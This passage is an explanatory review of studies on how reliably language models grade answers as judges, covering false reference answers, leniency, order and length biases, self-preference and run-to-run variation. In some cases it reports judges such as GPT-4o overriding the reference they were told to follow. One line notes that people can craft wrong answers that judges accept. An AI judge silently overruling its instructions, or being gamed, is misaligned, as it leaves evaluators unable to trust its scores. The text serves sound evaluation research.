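In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers that GPT-3.5 had written to school and textbook physics questions. Three people had also marked the answers. The table gives the average marking error as a share of the marks available for a question. The three people's average error on this scale was 0.051.

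| Judge | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |

The official solution helped every judge, but Gemini and Grok only slightly. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the mark without any reasoning first, so a judge that works through the problem might gain even less. All five judges graded worse with a false solution than with none. Yeadon and colleagues had a model create the false solutions, for example by changing a sign or doubling the main number. Krumdick and colleagues' finding about wrong references therefore holds for much stronger judges.

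The gap is still wide on hard questions. For *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition. They computed the reference answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B answered each question once from memory and once with each of five kinds of retrieval, and about 20% of its 4,530 answers were right. Three judges then marked the answers.

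| Judge | Reference? | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

These questions are nearly the worst case for a judge without a reference answer. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether a median taken over hundreds of papers is right. In another condition, Han and colleagues supplied eight retrieved passages, which raised Claude's kappa only to 0.58. The result is weak evidence about questions whose answers a strong model knows.

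Claude was much more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one, which partly fits Chen and colleagues' model. It still made more false acceptances (about 400) than false rejections (about 280), because four fifths of the answers were wrong. The two small judges accepted about half of the wrong answers, and both ranked the version without retrieval first, although it was right only 4% of the time.

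The small judges also did much worse with the reference than Chandak and colleagues' results suggest. A model with 1.7 billion parameters can easily compare two formulas, but Han and colleagues' judges had to find the claim in a few sentences of prose and apply a tolerance that varied with the type of question. On this task, Qwen3-8B accepted one wrong answer in six. Teams should test a small judge on their own answers before relying on it.

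Without a reference answer, Claude accepted wrong answers at very different rates depending on the version of the application, which matters a great deal when comparing versions. In the most accurate of the six versions, the answering model could query the database itself. Claude accepted 47% of this version's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the versions that retrieved text. An answer from a database query apparently looks trustworthy even when the query was wrong.

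The same could happen to the help assistant. Suppose 60% of its answers are correct, and a new version is no more accurate but sounds more authoritative. If the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts rises from 8% to 47% and nothing else changes, the score goes up by about 16 points.

### When there is no reference to use

When a customer asks the help assistant something new, it replies before anyone can write a reference answer. A judge that checks live answers, or picks the best of several drafts, therefore has to work without one. Both main studies also chose questions that suit references, while real customers ask plenty that do not. Krumdick and colleagues dropped answers their markers could not agree on, and Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their questions because they were vague without the multiple-choice options or had several right answers.

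Some answers are easier to check directly than to compare with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for any graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a loop. A correct answer may look nothing like the reference, but a short program can find the loop. Chen and colleagues mention checking the units of a result or a single step of a proof. If a customer asks the help assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up last month's invoices, many formulas would work, so the best test is to run the assistant's formula on a sample sheet.

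A single reference can also mislead a judge when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. A correct reference summary did not help by itself. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of sound ones passed, was 0.55 with the reference and 0.57 without it, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judge the news article improved precision, but adding the reference summary removed most of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

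Even then, the reference may be too narrow. Feng and colleagues' judges did better when they also had facts from a search. For questions about public facts, a judge that can search is a serious alternative to one that relies on a fixed reference answer.

Questions about a company's own product are harder to grade. A general model has no information about what the Business plan includes this month, so in Chen and colleagues' terms its *c* is close to zero. The judge must be given the current documentation, because checking an answer against the passages the assistant retrieved measures only faithfulness to those passages.

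Before relying on a reference-free judge, a team can estimate how well it will grade by having it answer the questions that already have references, under the same conditions it will have when grading. A judge that gets half of them wrong isn't fit to mark that kind of question. A high score is necessary but doesn't guarantee good grading, since GPT-4o often misjudged answers to questions it had solved. A published benchmark score is a poor substitute for this test. Chen and colleagues found that it overstates the relevant ability, partly because the model may have seen the benchmark's questions in training.

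Asking for a verdict of correct or incorrect is also better than asking for a rating. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single answers without references. The judges' ratings clustered near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next, probably because most answers seem good with nothing to compare them to.

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala advise checking a reference-free judge against reference-based grading on a sample. For the help assistant, a model could draft references for 50 of last week's questions from the current documentation, and a support agent could correct them. The judge would then grade the assistant's 50 answers twice, with and without the references, and the agent would read every answer on which the verdicts differ. Customers tend to ask the same things, so many of these references can be reused the following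 week if someone checks that they are still correct.

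## Swapped reference answers: when the grader believes something else

A correct reference answer helps only if the judge grades by it. A language model has its own answer to many questions, and when that differs from the reference, the model can grade by either. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced true references with false ones and checked whether 13 judges still followed them. Most of the judges often didn't. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5, the newest judge, lost only about two points.

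### One question, two references, two answers

One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The correct reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. Lee and colleagues replaced it with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. They used one candidate answer that named Buffon and another that named Joyce John II, and each judge graded both answers against both references.

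| Reference | Candidate answer | Right mark by the reference | Right mark by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | Incorrect |

Lee and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it agrees with the third column. With the false reference, a judge that always graded by the facts would score 0%, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%.

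The judges used OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt, which has no instruction for handling a reference answer that seems false. They graded answers to 1,000 questions from each of Natural Questions, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and to 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how fast their answers change. Three of the judges were OpenAI models, three were Meta's Llama models and seven were Alibaba's Qwen models, two of them trained to reason before answering.

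Lee and colleagues made four kinds of swap:

- Random: another answer from the same question set, of the same type where it has one, such as a person for a person.
- Plausible: a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann for Buffon.
- Popularity: either a very famous person, such as Elizabeth II, or a little-known one, such as Izumi Iimura.
- The judge's own belief: the answer the judge itself gives to the question, where this differs from the true reference.

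### Which answers the judges marked wrongly

The table shows four judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns are for the false reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Matching answers accepted | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
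| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

Accuracy with the false reference equals the average of the last two columns, as it should, except for a small inconsistency in the published figures for the reasoning version of Qwen.

GPT-4o scored 49.8% by rejecting about 86% of both kinds of answer, not by guessing. It seems to have required an answer to be true and also to match the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false. Under random swaps, most of the judges erred more often by rejecting answers that matched the reference. GPT-5 and the reasoning Qwen models more often made the opposite error, accepting nearly all the matching answers but also some true ones that contradicted the reference.

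Plausible swaps lowered scores less than random ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.1% to 77.1% on SciQ and by between 8 and 13 points on the other three datasets. These figures are probably a better guide to the effect of ordinary mistakes in an answer key, because few people writing a key would give an answer as implausible as Joyce John II. Random swaps do resemble one real accident, in which the answers in a spreadsheet shift down a row.

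Results on SciQ may exaggerate the problem further, because many of its answers are common nouns, such as "volcanoes", that fit none of the types used to match replacements, so a random replacement may make no sense. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the large losses on SciQ to how well models have learned basic science.

### How far the judge's own knowledge explains it

When the swapped reference was the judge's own answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. One question, for example, asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges understand the task, but that their parametric knowledge interferes when it contradicts the reference.

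Two other results support this. Famous replacements caused larger losses than obscure ones, presumably because a model has learned enough about Elizabeth II to rule out that she won a goalkeeping award. Losses were small for facts that change quickly, for which a model is less likely to have learned a firm answer.

The test with the judge's own answers is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The original references contradicted those answers, yet the judges graded about as well with the original references as with their own answers. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to make a judge ignore the reference. Many of the judges' answers may have been uncertain guesses, or may have differed from the reference only in wording. It seems that a judge ignores the reference only when the judge firmly believes another answer or the reference is absurd.

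### What changing the prompt did

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. This table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
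| Reasoning before the verdict | 39.3 | 7.6 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 41.1 | 5.7 |

Warning GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge, and explicitly ordering it not to use that knowledge, removed only a third of the loss from random swaps and hardly any of the loss from plausible ones.

Reasoning had opposite effects on the two kinds of swap. With random swaps on SciQ, it increased the loss in accuracy from 48.7 to 66.2 points, leaving an accuracy of at most 34%. A judge can score that low only if it accepts true answers more often than answers that match the reference, so GPT-4o was now mostly going by the facts. In one case, both the reference and the candidate named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, and marked the candidate incorrect. Lee and colleagues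 read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that GPT-4o had overridden the reference in this way in all of them.

When the swapped reference answers are plausible, reasoning and a majority vote together cut the loss by more than half. Lee and colleagues describe the benefit of prompting as limited, which seems too pessimistic for plausible swaps, the more realistic kind of error.

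Other researchers' prompts differ on what the judge should do. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge not to rely on external knowledge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) asks the judge whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer", but doesn't explain how to grade an answer that meets only one of these conditions.

### Is this a fundamental limit?

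In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points of accuracy across the four question sets and both main kinds of swap, and its accuracy with false references never fell below 95%. These results contradict their claims that the failure is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and that all of the judges lost substantial accuracy.

The paper is right that size doesn't solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model lost more than the 7-billion one on Natural Questions. The two versions of Qwen-3-30B are the same size, but the one trained to reason lost 14 points on SciQ while the other lost 49. Reasoning training doesn't fully explain the results either, since the smaller reasoning Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, still lost 40 points. The results are better evidence of a weakness in particular models, including many still used because they are cheap, than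 of a limit on all LLM judges.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on models released in 2026. The closest test of newer judges is by Yeadon and colleagues, whose judges made much larger marking errors when they had false physics solutions. None of the student answers was written to fit the false solution, so the test covers only the third row of the table about Buffon. GPT-4o usually followed the reference in that row too, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that judges can ignore a false reference.

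The physics judges also followed the false solutions only partly. On 652 answers that people had given full marks, a judge that fully followed the false solutions would have given almost no credit, an error close to 1. The average errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, depending on the judge. The prompt allowed credit for a correct alternative method, which may have led the judges to depart from the false solutions.

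Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested several newer models as judges on a related task. The judges reviewed answers that cited an internet technical standard after a later one had replaced it. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some conditions also a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the standards, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught. In the version shown in the last column, the judge could also report that the record and the documents disagreed.

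| Judge | Caught from documents alone | Caught with the faulty record | Caught with a warning that the record was incomplete | Conflict reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

These judges relied too heavily on the record, even when the same prompt contained contrary evidence. This result doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' explanation, because a record isn't a reference answer and a model is much less likely to have a firm belief about a technical standard than about Mowgli's enemy. But it suggests that for obscure facts, newer judges are more likely to follow a bad reference than to overrule a good one.

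### Where the conflict arises in practice

A judge has no beliefs about most of a company's private facts, so it has nothing to set against the reference. Conflict is more likely when the judge has a general expectation. For example, many software companies include SSO only in their most expensive plan, so a judge might doubt a reference that puts it in a cheaper one.

Facts that changed recently are a greater risk, especially if they had been stable for years. If a well-known product is renamed after the judge was trained, the new reference is correct and the name the judge learned is out of date. The judge can't distinguish this reference from one of Lee and colleagues' false ones. The small losses on fast-changing facts are weak evidence that this risk is small, because models seldom learn firm answers about those facts.

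Some test sets contain false references on purpose. To check that an assistant reads its documents instead of answering from memory, developers can edit a passage so that it names Perth as the capital of Australia. The reference is then "Perth", and an assistant that answers "Canberra" fails. If the grader made errors at the rates GPT-4o did with random swaps on SciQ, an assistant that always followed the edited passages would score 14.0% and one that always ignored them would score 14.5%, so the test would be useless. Test sets with fictional content have the same problem if they reuse real names.

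### Should a judge overrule a wrong reference?

Lee and colleagues think a judge should follow the reference even when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training, and they want evaluation methods that enforce this. The main argument for their view is that it gives the score a clear meaning. If a judge follows the reference on some questions and its training on others, nobody can tell what a change in the score measures, and replacing the judge changes which answers count as correct. A mistake in a written reference is also easier to find and correct than one a model learned in training.

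The judge may also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question first and use their own answer as a guide. This helped them catch wrong answers when their own answer was right, but they marked correct answers down when it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o could barely grade questions it had failed, which is another reason to distrust its corrections.

A judge can also wrongly reject answers mostly on one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models using judges that had no reference answers and a strict cutoff for accepting an answer. The judges accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of correct answers about the capitals of former countries, such as Yugoslavia. Using several judges helped little, because they tended to reject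 the same correct answers. A judge with a similar weakness on one of the help assistant's products could reject most of the good answers about that product and still have acceptable average accuracy.

The argument for letting the judge overrule a reference is that customers need true answers, and a judge that follows a false reference penalizes the application for giving them. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of how well models remember conversations, includes a question whose reference gave the wrong day of the week. Two people followed the reference and marked a correct answer wrong, while the LLM judge checked the conversation and accepted the answer. Feng and colleagues' fact-checkers also found many true answers that had been marked wrong because the reference lists were outdated or incomplete.

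However, the judge in *Locomo-Plus* could check the reference against the conversation, which is a much better basis for disagreeing with it than memory alone. For the help assistant, a current pricing page should count as evidence against an old reference, but a judge's general impression of software prices should not.

Whichever rule a team chooses, a single mark doesn't show whether the answer, the reference or the grader was wrong. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the same passing mark to 34 math answers that a strict matching program had rejected. One of the researchers reviewed them and found 18 correct answers that the program could not match, 6 with a defective reference and 10 that GPT-5.5 should have rejected.

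### Reporting the match and the doubt separately

A reasonable compromise is to ask the judge to report separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong, with evidence if it does. Only the first judgment counts toward the score. A person checks the second and, if the reference is wrong, corrects it and grades every version of the application again.

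The judge would mark "Yes, since March" as not matching the help assistant's outdated January reference and report that the current pricing page contradicts the reference.

Until someone has checked the references that the judge flags as doubtful, the team can report a range for accuracy. Suppose 205 of 250 answers match their references, a score of 82%, and the judge flags the references for 3 of those answers and for 12 of the other 45. If the 235 unflagged references are correct, the true accuracy is between 202/250 and 217/250, or about 81% to 87%.

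The judge may not report a conflict with the reference, though. In the test by Shah and colleagues, only Gemini often used the option to do so. Across all four judges, there were only two false reports on correct answers. A reported conflict is therefore well worth checking, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the reference is right. The option was one entry in a list of possible reasons. A separate question that the judge has to answer every time might work better, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

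Warning the judges that the record was incomplete worked better for three of the four, but it brought back false alarms. On 48 correct answers that cited a standard still in force, GPT-5.5's false alarms rose from 0 to 8 and Gemini's from 0 to 6. That might be acceptable if an alarm only sends the reference to a person to check, but not if it changes the score.

A team can also check its references before grading by giving a model each question, its reference and the current documentation, but no candidate answer. This takes one call per question instead of one per answer and, as with FactForm's notes, a wrong answer can't influence the check.

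A team can easily repeat Lee and colleagues' experiment on its own judge. For each of 50 questions, the team changes the reference to a plausible wrong value, writes one answer that fits the true reference and one that fits the false one, and has the judge grade both answers against both references, for 200 gradings in all. The set should include some questions that the judge is likely to answer correctly without a reference, because it is most likely to ignore the reference on those.

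## Thirteen judges grading the same trivia answers

GPT-4o marked 98.5% of Lee and colleagues' science answers correctly when the reference was true. But those answers were easy to mark, because each one gave either the reference answer or a completely different one. Real answers also leave out surnames, add dates and put the fact inside a longer sentence. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) collected answers like these from nine models and compared human marks with those of thirteen judges, of which eleven were language models and two were string rules. The study appeared at a workshop in 2025 and its models are now old, but research from 2026 tests several of the same points.

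### One set of answers, thirteen sets of marks

The nine models answered the same 400 TriviaQA questions, which gave 3,600 answers. They were GPT-4 Turbo, two versions of Mistral 7B and six versions of Llama 2. The Llama 2 models came in three sizes, each with a base version and a chat version that had further training to follow instructions. Each judge received the question, the list of reference answers and one model's answer, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect".

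The human graders also marked answers against the references. An answer had to contain everything in the reference, so "December" was wrong if the reference was "December 20", but it could add details that were not false. On a sample of 1,200 answers, three graders agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. Because people rarely disagree on this task, most differences between a judge and the human marks are the judge's mistakes.

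The table shows eight of the judges. According to the human graders, the nine models answered 69.8% of the questions correctly on average. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the nine models with the human ranking. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same.

| Judge | Scott's pi | Average score given | Largest error on one model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 72.4% | +7.5 points | 0.97 |
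| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 71.2% | +8.3 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 68.6% | −4.3 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 79.4% | +18.3 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 79.8% | +18.3 | 0.93 |
| Containment | 0.64 | 55.0% | −21.5 | 0.98 |
| Exact match | 0.47 | 40.6% | −56.3 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | 71.8% | +17.3 | 0.78 |

Even the best judges agreed with the human graders much less than those graders agreed with each other. Thakur and colleagues write that these judges' scores differ from the human ones by up to five points, but their published scores show differences of 7.5 and 8.25 points, both on answers from the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Exact match accepted only one of that model's 400 answers, so the model probably added words to nearly all of them.

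Much of this does not show up in raw agreement. Llama 3 8B, which is not in the table, agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers, yet its pi was 0.59 and its scores were 13 points too high on average. An accurate average can be just as misleading. Gemma 2B's average score was only two points from the human average because it scored some models far too high and others far too low.

### How a judge with low agreement can rank well

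Containment had a pi of only 0.64, but it put the nine models in almost the same order as people did. If *s* is the true share of correct answers, the score a judge reports is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{specificity}) + s \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system and add up to more than 1, the reported score always rises with the true one, so the grader ranks the systems correctly even when every score is wrong. Thakur and colleagues' estimates for Mistral 7B as a grader imply a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 74%, so the score it gives a system is roughly 26 points plus 0.7 times the true one. A true difference of ten points between two systems becomes a reported difference of seven points in the same direction.

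The ranking fails when the judge's error rates differ between systems. Llama 3.1 70B was within two points of the human score on eight of the nine models, but its error of 8.25 points on the ninth placed that model above two that people had scored higher. A company that compares two versions of its help assistant should check the judge against human marks on both.

Thakur and colleagues report that Mistral 7B ranked the models better than the two large Llama judges, but this result is fragile. Their correlations are averages over random sets of six models, and on the scores for all nine, Mistral ranked them slightly worse than the Llama judges did. Human graders also scored three of the models within one point of each other, so a judge that swaps them has hardly made an error.

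### The mistakes the judges made

Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type and counted how many of each GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama 3 70B rejected 97%. For under-specified answers, the rates were only 34% and 23%. For example, one question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey, and an answer that lists "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers is wrong under the guidelines.

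Whether that answer should fail is debatable. The judges in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) made the opposite error, rejecting under-specified legal answers that people accepted. An explicit rule for under-specified answers is therefore useful. For example, if the Business plan includes SSO only with annual billing, the help assistant's reference answer should specify whether "Yes, it's included" is enough.

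The judges also tended to be lenient. Thakur and colleagues describe a judge by two probabilities. The judge marks an answer by the guidelines with probability *P*<sub>c</sub>. Otherwise, it accepts the answer with probability *P*<sub>+</sub>, regardless of its content. It therefore accepts a share (1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>)*P*<sub>+</sub> of the wrong answers and rejects a share (1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>+</sub>) of the correct ones. These shares are 34% and less than 1% for Llama 2 70B, and 9% and 4% for GPT-4 Turbo.

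The paper treats a judge as lenient if its *P*<sub>+</sub> is above 0.5, as it was for most of the judges. But a judge raises the overall score only if its *P*<sub>+</sub> is greater than the share of answers that are correct. GPT-4 Turbo's *P*<sub>+</sub> was 0.69 and about 70% of the answers were correct, so its errors nearly canceled out. If an application were right only 40% of the time, the same judge would score it almost four percentage points too high.

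Longer instructions helped only the best judges, and only slightly. The shortest of the four prompts had about 45 tokens and contained only a request for a verdict, while the longest had about 300 and included rules and examples. Most of the weaker judges agreed less with people as the prompt grew, perhaps because they could not follow so many rules.

Some failures were more basic. Many of the judges occasionally rejected answers that exactly matched one of the references. Some, notably Llama 2 70B, also accepted a fair number of answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". These tests take almost no effort, so a team can run them on any judge before using it to grade real answers.

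### The same points in 2026

Newer judges make far fewer mistakes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models on marking 600 answers to very hard questions against references. Each model used three prompts at two levels of reasoning effort, for 60 setups in all. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. These figures are probably too high, because the study treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the setups agreed, so a mistake that all the judges shared would count as correct. People resolved only the other 47 answers.

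*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) provides a better check, using human marks for four models' answers to questions about little-known facts. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts agreed with these marks at a kappa of 0.82 to 0.88 and ranked the models in the same order. It scored all four too high, but only by 0.9 to 2.0 points.

Recent models can still be lenient graders. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers for ten facts each. It marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present but only 0.1% of the present facts as missing, so failures on exact matches may now be rare. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of an assistant for university policies, GPT-5.4 graded correctness from 0 to 2. Its scores averaged 1.44, while people's averaged 1.24, and agreement between them was low (kappa of 0.14). GPT-5.4 graded from the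 retrieved passages without a reference answer, and judges without a reference tend to be more lenient, as the finance questions showed.

The effect of a detailed prompt has changed. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, it barely affected accuracy but made the judges stricter. False acceptances were 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. The choice of model affected strictness even more. On answers where nearly all the setups agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change an application's score even if both are equally accurate.

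Rankings are still more reliable than individual marks. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) graded long answers to German law problems, on which human graders often disagree. Agreement between its judge and human graders was only 0.60 (kappa), but the ranking of 12 systems was stable across six judges.

### Order, length, tone and family resemblance

Researchers have documented several biases in LLM judges, mostly by having a judge choose the better of two answers. Some of these biases matter much less when a judge marks one short answer against a reference.

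The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, suggest that a judge often forms a new standard for each comparison instead of applying a fixed one to each question. This fits their finding that judges were about three times as inconsistent when the answers were close in quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed pairs of answers to 21 judges in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from an even split by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8 and Qwen 3 8B by 19. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in several languages, judges favored the first answer in every language and on every criterion.

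When a judge grades a single answer, only the order of the reference answers can be changed. Thakur and colleagues found that this order affected most of the smaller judges, which were more likely to accept an answer if the matching reference came early. Llama 2 7B rejected "Granite City" as a name for Aberdeen with the references in one order and accepted it when they were reordered.

Judges may also prefer longer answers, plausibly because longer answers are often more complete and a judge without a clear criterion uses length as a sign of quality. Recent measurements conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favored longer answers 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while two small models favored them slightly less than people did. Norman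 and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the conflict. *PRIMEAPE*'s measure is more useful because it compares judges with people, who sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer answer.

A response's length should matter little when the question asks for a short fact, because the response either contains the reference answer or doesn't. But a long response has more room for false additions and multiple guesses, so the grading prompt needs a rule for both, like the one in SimpleQA's prompt.

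A confident tone or tidy formatting may have a halo effect, raising an answer's marks for other qualities. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google recommends separate judges for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, to limit this. Commey also warns that judges reward confident wrong answers, but lists the size of the effect only as "variable". Han and colleagues' test on solar cells comes closest to measuring it. Claude Opus 5.5 readily accepted wrong answers from a database query when it had no reference, but accepted almost none when it had one. An authoritative manner seems to have little effect on grades when the judge has a reference, though this is one test with mostly numerical answers.

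The last of these biases is a preference for answers from the judge's own model or its relatives. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists explanations from earlier research: the judge favors text that is familiar, or that it would have been likely to write. The bias is hard to measure because a judge's relatives may write better answers. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges rated texts from three models under a neutral label and generally scored their own family's higher. The exception was Anthropic's Sonnet, which scored its own family's lower.

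Evidence that judges favor answers from their own model family is weak for short answers, which leave little room for a family style. Thakur and colleagues' GPT-4 Turbo judge scored its own answers 1.5 points lower than people did. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own answers 2.0 points too high and the other three models' answers 0.9 to 1.5 points too high, which is a small difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded only answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least 96.6% of its errors in each of its setups were false acceptances. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this may be family preference, but without answers from other models they can't distinguish it from general leniency. Choosing a judge from a different family than the application's model is still a simple precaution.

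People can also deliberately write wrong answers that a judge will accept, so a judge's score is less trustworthy when someone has a reason to do this.

### Repeated runs

A judge can return different verdicts when it grades the same answer more than once. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, but small rounding differences in the provider's computers can still change the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

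Totals vary much less than single verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run at temperature zero with nothing changed. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Marking against a reference seems steadier. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only the judges' reasoning effort, 2.0% of the verdicts changed, including any changes due to random variation. On the answers where the judges disagreed most, 13.5% changed.

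To see what repetition can fix, suppose a judge scores answers on a scale and each mark is the true value plus a constant bias *b* plus random noise with variance σ². For the average of *n* independent runs, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More runs shrink the second term toward zero and leave the first unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, describes the result as "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Each judge in that audit was nearly equally severe at temperatures 0 and 0.7.

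Taking the majority of repeated right-or-wrong verdicts can increase errors, because voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is right. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 70% of the time, the majority of five runs will accept it 84% of the time.

A very stable judge can therefore be a poor one. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' test, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest preference for one position. Swapping the answers revealed this preference, which running the judge again would not have done. Zhu points out that repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output. A team has to vary the wording to learn how much the score depends on it, and needs correct marks for comparison to learn whether the judge is too lenient.

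Repeating runs also does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test set. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that between a fifth and three quarters of the neighboring pairs in its rankings were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because there were too few prompts. Variation between runs added at most one more such pair. If the help assistant's team can collect only 1,000 verdicts, it will usually learn more from grading 1,000 different questions once than from grading 200 questions five times each.

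### Panels of judges

A panel of different models can correct for one judge's bias by outvoting its mistakes, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

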